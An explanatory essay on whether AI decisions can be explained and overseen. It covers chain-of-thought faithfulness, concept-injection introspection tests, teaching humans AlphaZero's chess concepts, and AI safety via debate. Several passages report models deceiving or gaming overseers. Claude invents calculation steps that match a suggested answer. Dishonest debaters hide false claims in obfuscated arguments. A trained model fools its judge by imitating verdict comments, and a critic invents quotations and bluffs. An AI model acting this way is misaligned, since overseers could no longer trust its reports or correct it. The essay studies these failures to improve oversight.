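The same research found that the model's explanations are sometimes faithful. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its chain of thought matched the steps inside the network. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, its chain of thought described a calculation that left no trace in the network. If the researchers suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it and invented steps that led there. A person who read only the chain of thought could easily have found all of these explanations convincing.

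### Reporting the weight of each factor

In the mortgage example, an applicant would want to know how much each of her features counted. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether a model can report this about its own choices. They invented 100 decision-makers, each choosing between options of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators. They assigned each decision-maker random weights for five features, so one might prefer small flats with low ceilings. They then trained GPT-4o on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing it the weights.

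The researchers then asked the model, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighing each feature. Its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices revealed, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. GPT-4o without this training scored 0.10, so common sense about what people like does not explain the result. After the researchers trained the model to report the correct weights for half of the decision-makers, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. This second round of training also improved the model's reports about preferences it already had.

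A correlation of 0.74 leaves nearly half of the variation in the weights unaccounted for, and five features are far fewer than the hundred in the mortgage example. But the result shows that developers can train a model to explain its decisions more accurately. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the model does this by introspection. It may have learned facts about its preferences along with the preferences themselves.

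### Inserted concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested more directly whether models can detect their own internal states by inserting concepts into a model's activations. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, he asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to one layer, and asked whether the model detected a thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

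Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best choice of layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have guessed from its own output. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even successful trials verify only that the model detected the injection and named the concept. Lindsey warns that the model may have invented its descriptions of what the thought was like.

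Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The better one, Qwen3-235B, detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named at most 13.9% correctly. When it named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about three-quarters of the time. The model seems to detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

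It had no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection, though with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 10%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that an injection can also cause a different kind of false alarm by pushing a model towards answering yes. In one of Lederman and Mahowald's settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so this bias explains only part of the result.

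Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Two open models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect anything unusual, rather than monitor their own internal states. They add that training could probably teach models to tell the difference.

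Detection rates change with training and prompting. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the detection rate of Google's Gemma3-27B rose from 10.8% to 63.8% when researchers removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model may have learned to deny having thoughts at all. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

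A low score in one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit. A high score would also be weak evidence that a model can explain its decisions, since noticing the word "bread" is far easier than explaining why one plan is better than another.

Anthropic's work on a "global workspace", a small set of unspoken words in its models, suggests which internal processes a model can report. When researchers replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in this set, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Anthropic estimates that the set makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the model is less able to report the rest. But without the set, Claude's multi-step reasoning almost completely failed, though it could still write fluently and recall facts. If stronger models work the same way, the part they can report may include much of their deliberate planning, which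 overseers most need to know about.

### Confabulation in people

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot explain themselves either. He cites experiments on split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described one case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken claw to the half of a patient's brain that controls speech and a snowy scene to the other half. The patient pointed to a picture of a chicken with one hand and a picture of a shovel with the other. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

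Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation while believing it. Yampolskiy adds that people cannot say how they recognise a face. He says these failures support the idea that unexplainability is a "universal impossibility result" for all sufficiently complex minds.

The split-brain case is weak evidence for this, because surgery had cut the speaking half of the brain off from the real reason. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson provided better evidence, from healthy people, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

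Nisbett and Wilson also found that observers who had only heard about a situation often guessed the same reasons that the people in it gave. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using general beliefs about why people do things. Claude's account of addition looks similar, since it described how people usually add. Lederman and Mahowald also compare their results to this theory, because their models detected a real change and then made up its content.

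But Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their own behavior accurately when the real cause is noticeable and seems a plausible reason. This may be why the models in Young's study acknowledged explicit hints fairly often.

These findings do not support a universal limit on explanation. The patient chose the shovel with the left hand because of the snow, and many shoppers chose the stockings on the right because of their position. The researchers could give these short, accurate explanations even though the people who made the choices could not.

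People also oversee one another without faithful self-reports. A bank that suspects a loan officer of prejudice can compare her decisions on similar applicants instead of relying on her account of her reasons. With an AI, the bank can also run the same application again with only one detail changed, which would not work with an officer who remembers the first version.

However, people overseeing a superintelligence might not know which detail to change. They have a fair idea with a human employee, because similar things would sway the overseers themselves.

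## Experiments on teaching people what superhuman systems know

Yampolskiy's third premise is that some decisions have full explanations that no human can grasp. Researchers can already test a small part of this premise because programs play chess and Go far better than any person. They can try to teach experts an idea that only the program uses, then measure whether the experts learned it.

### How much people can hold in mind

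Yampolskiy bases the premise partly on short-term memory, which he says holds about seven items. The figure comes from psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Later estimates are lower. In *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), Nelson Cowan estimates that the central memory store holds three to five meaningful items in young adults.

But an item can contain a lot of information. Miller called the items "chunks" and described how people make them bigger. One man who learned to read groups of binary digits as single numbers could repeat about 40 binary digits. William Chase and Herbert Simon found the same effect in *Perception in Chess* (1973). After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could put about 16 pieces back in place and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner.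 The master's advantage came from recognizing familiar groups of pieces, so a limit on the number of items does not fix how much information a trained person can take in.

The limit on how many things a person can relate at once is harder to get around. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, debt might count against young mortgage applicants more than old ones. In a three-way interaction, that difference might depend on whether the applicant already owns a home. People have to consider all the variables together to see the pattern. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction people did no better than chance. Yampolskiy's mortgage network has a hundred features,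 which can form about 75 million groups of five.

Writing things down doesn't solve this problem by itself, since Halford's participants already had the graphs in front of them. Chunking can help by combining variables. For example, a loan officer can replace an applicant's debt and income with their ratio. This loses nothing if the network treats everyone with the same ratio alike, but otherwise the officer will misunderstand the network. Halford's team chose problems that people could not easily simplify this way.

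People may simplify a task that exceeds the limit. In a University of Queensland press release (2005), Halford warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a version of the task that leaves some aspects out, and so make the wrong decision. A listener could therefore lose parts of even a complete explanation.

Teams can hold more information than one person, but five specialists who each understand one variable do not necessarily understand how all five interact. A team can also spend years on a problem, invent new chunks and build tools. Halford's experiment tested individuals on set questions, so it doesn't show what a team could achieve this way.

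IQ scores only rank people, so they can't support Yampolskiy's claim that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 are out of reach. He also cites scores on the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, as evidence that harder subjects demand more ability. Prospective mathematics students average 163 on its quantitative part, compared with 148 for prospective history students. But these averages reflect who applies, and are weak evidence of the minimum score someone would need to learn the material, given enough time.

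Yampolskiy also grants that it takes less intelligence to understand an algorithm than to create one. If it takes much less, people might be able to learn many things from a superintelligence that they could never have discovered on their own.

### Whether some truths are closed to people

Philosophers disagree about whether there is any limit to what people can learn. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if the mind's ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that thing. Monkeys may be unable to grasp some things that people can, and rats some things that monkeys can. McGinn sees no reason why people should be free of such limits, and he argues that they cannot grasp the link between brain and consciousness.

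The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained, using computers if they lack speed or memory. He thinks a truth that remained out of reach even with that help would be no different from the supernatural.

Deutsch's conclusion is hard to derive from the power of computation alone, because a person with enough paper could carry out every step of a program and still have no idea what it was doing. Being able to understand a decision after a thousand years of study also doesn't help someone who has to approve it today. McGinn's comparison with animals is not conclusive either, because monkeys cannot write down what they learn and build on it for centuries. Perhaps language and writing remove the barriers that other animals face.

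Experiments can't settle whether superintelligent decisions can be explained to humans. Teaching people a concept successfully shows only that they could understand that one concept, and they may fail to learn another because it was taught badly. But experiments can show whether the best human experts can still understand the concepts that today's superhuman programs use.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

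The most direct test used the chess program AlphaZero. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although the network was never trained on human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that human players lack.

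They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one had not. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations, meaning a list of weights that turns the activations into a single score, which satisfied this condition at every step:

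v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here v is the direction, z⁺ is the list of activations in the chosen continuation, and z⁻ is the list at the same step of a worse one. The score is therefore at least as high in the chosen continuation as in the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The method favours directions in which most weights are zero, because the researchers wanted each concept to be as simple as possible.

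Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they checked whether another network could learn the concept each direction represented. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

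The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

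The students were four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts. They first tried to find AlphaZero's move in four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations but no name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports the players' scores anonymously.

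| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, to provoke a pawn move, and then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough that White could later sacrifice the queen and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

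Another concept involved playing for space while a pawn behind. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player had probably not learned the concept. They also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

The study had no control group, so nobody solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, or with a lesson made of random AlphaZero moves. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with only four per concept, the second set could well have been easier by chance. Players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this experienced are less prone to it. They did run the comparison with random positions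 when the student was a neural network.

The sample is also small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If the lessons had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

The players had a fixed amount of time, and more might have helped them. The search covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, which may be easier to teach than others. The filters also selected for easier concepts, since they kept only those that another network could learn quickly. The study therefore gives some evidence that people can learn superhuman concepts, but it doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn.

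It also tested whether players could use a concept, not whether they could describe it. The researchers admit that it may not be clear what the example positions for a concept have in common. A grandmaster who learns from examples may therefore understand something that nobody has put into words. That understanding would help the grandmaster play chess, but it would be hard to explain in a safety report.

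### What Go players learned

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs, and there are enough of them for a much larger study. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to calculate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. They subtracted that reduction, in percentage points, from 100 to score the move. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player's move scored 97.

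The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and similar programs became available. *Computers and chess masters* cites another study that found a gain of about two percentage points within two years, with younger players improving much more than older ones. The gain applies to every move, so it can add up over a game.

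To test whether players had memorised the programs' moves without understanding them, Shin and colleagues removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These tests are good evidence that players learned something they could apply to new positions.

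The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* also describes a natural experiment, a kind of comparison the grandmaster study lacked. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

Some of what players learned is easy to describe. They had always been taught to play a move called a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo's Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind said that this idea is now part of Go knowledge. He added that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner patterns people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with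 its own, which top players now study.

The programs remain far ahead, though. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has exceeded a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the rating formula holds over a gap this large, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Go players have learned many of the programs' ideas but still cannot judge every move.

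Better play is also only indirect evidence of understanding. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have studied how machines learn strategies much more than how well players understand those strategies.

### Passing a machine's discovery on

A society that relied on a few experts to understand AI would also need those experts to teach their successors. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people could preserve a machine's strategy after the machine was gone.

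Researchers paid 1,155 people to play a game in which each of ten moves along a network won or lost points. The obvious strategy, taking the best immediate reward on each move, earned at most 2,000 points. A better strategy accepted three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each, and earned up to 2,650. The researchers divided players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were programs that had already learned the better strategy.

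Later players chose a member of the previous generation to watch and copy. They could see each candidate's average score but not whether the candidate was a person or a machine. They then had to solve new networks, so repeating the moves they had watched would not work.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned the strategy in all 15 populations where machines had played in the first generation, and it survived to the last generation in nine of them. About 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation of these 15 populations wrote that one should accept losses, although nobody had told them so in words.

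The experiment separates how hard an idea is to discover from how hard it is to learn. The strategy was almost impossible for people to find in the time they had, but it can be stated in one sentence: accept early losses to reach bigger rewards later. That makes it close to the best case for learning from machines. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that strategies requiring long, exact sequences of moves were too complex for people to learn and pass on. A superintelligence's plan might be more like those complex strategies. Even the easy strategy disappeared from six populations within four generations, although larger populations or deliberate teaching might have preserved it.

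### Explanations that made learners worse

An accurate explanation can also do harm. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021), Lun Ai and colleagues had a program learn logical rules for winning noughts and crosses, then used the rules to teach people. They disguised the game so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

Ai and colleagues predicted that an explanation would help only if it was simple enough for a person to learn and took less mental effort to apply than solving the problem without it. People who received explanations that met both conditions played significantly better than people who learned by themselves without an explanation. People whose explanations did not meet the conditions played significantly worse than those who learned by themselves.

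The rules were correct, so people were not deceived. They probably did worse because they spent effort on a rule they could not use, when they could have worked out the move themselves. If this can happen in a game as easy as noughts and crosses, people overseeing an AI should not assume that more explanation is always better. They can test an explanation by comparing the decisions of people who have it with those of people who don't.

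### Perfect play that experts could not learn

Chess endgames provide the clearest examples of correct decisions that experts could not learn to make. When only a few pieces are left, a computer can work backwards from every possible checkmate and store the best move for every position. The resulting table is never wrong. For king and queen against king and rook, it covers about 15 million arrangements of the pieces.

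Textbooks treated that ending as a fairly easy win for the queen. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used his table to defend against Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion. Browne started from a position that the queen can win in 31 moves with perfect play, but he failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. After about two weeks of study, he tried again from a similar position and captured the rook on the 50th move, which was enough to win but still far from perfect play.

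Two bishops against a knight proved harder. Since 1851, experts had believed that the knight's side could often hold a draw, but Thompson's table showed that the bishops nearly always win, sometimes only after more than 60 moves. John Roycroft, an endgame specialist, tried to master this ending with the table's help but never learned to play it reliably. He described the attempt in *Expert against Oracle* (1988).

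Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, explained such failures by what he called the "human window". People can use knowledge only if it requires a manageable amount of both memory and calculation. A player who knows only the rules of chess has too much to calculate, while a player with the table has too much to remember. The two complete descriptions of AlphaZero miss the window for the same reasons, since the training program leaves too much to calculate and the list of weights is too long to remember.

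People can sometimes turn a chess endgame table into knowledge that a person can learn. For *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* (1994), the grandmaster John Nunn studied Thompson's tables and worked out methods that human players could follow. These methods leave out most of what is in the tables, and a player who uses them may take longer than necessary to win, such as 45 moves instead of 31, but the result is the same.

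This has not worked for other endings. In the 1990s, Lewis Stiller's computer searches found forced wins more than 200 moves long. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster would be no better at these endings than someone who had learned the game the day before. These endings are the closest match to what Yampolskiy calls incomprehensibility, because the complete account of them is perfectly accurate but nobody understands it. However, nobody has proved that a shorter account is impossible, and a player with the table can still check whether any move is right.

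## Experiments on judging arguments beyond the judge's ability

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed overseeing advanced AI by having two AIs dispute the answer to a question in short statements, with a person deciding which of them won. The person only has to follow the step on which the AIs still disagree at the end, not the whole explanation. If this works, Yampolskiy's fourth premise is wrong, because people could oversee a decision without understanding it, much as a chess player can check a move against an endgame table without understanding the move.

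### How a dispute narrows to one step

Suppose an AI claims that there are 173 prime numbers between 1 and 1,024, when there are 172. The judge has no time to count them, so a second AI challenges the claim. The first AI must then state how many primes are in each half of the range. It gives the correct figure of 97 for the numbers up to 512, which leaves 76 for the rest. The challenger knows that the upper half contains only 75 primes, so it disputes that half. The first AI has to split its 76 the same way, and at least one of the new figures must again be wrong. After ten splits, a single number is left. The first AI might have to claim that 561 is prime, which the judge can reject by dividing 561 by 3.

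The judge only has to add a few numbers and check whether a single number is prime. Each split halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion billion would take only about 60 splits. If the first AI had told the truth, the challenger could not have won, because every figure it disputed would have been correct. The judge learns that the claim is false, but not how to count the primes.

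Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They model the judge as a program, H, that can make only quick checks. If H reads a single written argument about a question q, it can settle questions whose answers have a short proof, a class known as NP. In a debate, H gives its verdict after a series of statements, and the first AI can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

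The first AI in a debate can win if it has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ from the other AI, it has an answer x₂, and so on until the judge agrees. If both AIs argue perfectly, the judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation took. Complexity theorists call the class of such questions PSPACE and believe it is much larger than NP.

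In Go, a written argument that a move wins would have to include an answer to every possible reply, and to every reply to those answers. But two perfect players can play the game out from that move, and a novice can count the score.

The theorem assumes that the AIs have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes on the final check. For real systems, Irving and colleagues assume without proof that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The two AIs must also be about equally strong, and the rules must give them no reason to collude. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

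An experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a program as the judge instead of a human. The program tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, the honest one won for 88.9% of images. When the dishonest debater did not have to commit to a digit, the honest one won for 74.4%.

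The final step may also involve concepts that the judge does not understand. In one of their examples, two AIs dispute a proof in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. They agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who understands none of these terms can still see that it must be unique, because this follows logically from what the AIs agree on. But if two AIs disagreed about whether an economic plan was too risky, the final step might depend on a concept that the judge could not apply by following a rule.

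Yampolskiy argues that an advanced AI could use its knowledge of human psychology to design manipulative explanations, and he is surprised that anyone would make people the targets of competing explanations. Irving and colleagues admit that training an AI to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive, but they argue that an AI can win by exposing its opponent's manipulation and that short statements leave little room for manipulation. Exposing manipulation helps only if the judge believes the AI that exposes it, which researchers can test.

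### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, the challenger always knows which half contains the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues held debates between people about physics questions and found that real debaters often don't know where the error is. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither side could find the mistake. The researchers called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

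*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a dishonest AI can hide a false statement in a debate, using a number that is the product of two huge primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest AI claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Both AIs know that at least one of these statements is false. But the honest AI would have to factor the number to find out which, and much of modern encryption relies on this being infeasible.

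The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because correct ones can be long too. A dishonest challenger can always say that a correct argument must have a flaw somewhere. Random checks don't help much, because they can easily miss a single wrong step.

An honest AI could avoid the problem of obfuscated arguments by writing out its whole argument in steps that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version may be far too long for even the AI to produce, although the AI's own reasoning is short. Debate was supposed to make writing out the whole argument unnecessary, but obfuscated arguments make it necessary again.

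Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the challenger doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each combination of these claims is to be true. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims to debate further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward only if it is right about the direction, and the reward is larger when the estimator's error is larger. A person judges the last claim.

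Suppose a dishonest prover gives ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, even though the prover's conclusion is certainly false. To win, the prover would have to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, and it doesn't know enough to do so.

The proof shows that an honest prover can win against any estimator, and that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that wins on average without vastly more computing power. The first result requires that the prover know the answer to every smaller claim and that the argument be "stable", meaning that small errors in the smaller claims rarely overturn the conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

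For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, up to a sixth of all the studies could have fatal flaws without reversing the majority. Here ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead depends on all ten of its steps being right, ρ is 10. Learning anything useful in training takes on the order of ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

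Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AIs could submit proofs to a proof assistant and use debate for everything else. The debate protocol rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones. This is safe, but people might turn down a superintelligence's best plan as a result.

The guarantee also has practical limits. Each additional smaller claim multiplies the proved bound on the estimator's computing power by roughly eight. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find the estimator another way. Three coauthors found an error in the original main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrected it with a new definition of stability.

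Some knowledge may be impossible to check through any form of debate. Barnes and Christiano's group noted that debate checks step-by-step reasoning, while a system's answers may also draw on patterns learned from a huge amount of data. Similarly, a doctor who recognises a rare disease at a glance may have no chain of reasoning to dispute.

### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early result. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not see. Two language models with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In "consultancy", where a single model argued for an answer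 that was wrong half the time, human judges scored 78%. AI judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without help.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. The debate result is good evidence against Yampolskiy's objection in this setting, where an opponent could answer every misleading argument. But the judges lacked only the text of the story, so a genuine quotation could supply the missing fact. Nothing suggests that they would have struggled to understand the story itself.

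In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, programming and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. But judges who could see all the information did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two pairs. In the successful pairs,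 the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking themselves when they had a critic.

Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds added almost nothing to the benefit of one critique. The theorem depends on many rounds that narrow a dispute, so experiments like these mainly test whether a second opinion helps. They provide little evidence about whether an AI could lead a person through 60 splits to a single step.

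Human judges often have prior opinions, and they may trust the AI too much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to help people who have seen the answer of an AI that is usually right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 on which they already had beliefs. They were right 70.1% of the time with debate, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

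A larger study found that debate helped people more than it helped AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. About half of them started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

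| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for consultancy and Claude Sonnet 4 were not statistically significant. The gain for individual people was, but with roughly 90 judges, their accuracy of 57.6% after the debate is not clearly better than chance. There were two possible answers, so guessing again at random would have scored about 50%. Votes were more accurate than individual judgments. Among judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, though only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

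Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss the debate with one another. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

### What happens when AIs train to win

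In most of these experiments, the debaters were not trained to beat the judge. The experiments that did include such training are the closest to what Yampolskiy fears, because an AI trained this way could learn the judge's weaknesses.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by adding comments that imitated the judge's verdict, and by late in training it did this in almost every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak.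 A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

That stability matters more than the two extra points. The researchers could see accuracy fall because they had an answer key, but people overseeing a superintelligence would often have none, so they would not know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early tests without a word limit, it won almost every debate with long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed in capital letters. Adding a round in which the first model could reply made the judge more accurate again. The researchers think current models will fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. Yampolskiy is right about the danger, but the experiment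 shows that an opposing model and simple rules can reduce it.

### Training models to write solutions that others can check

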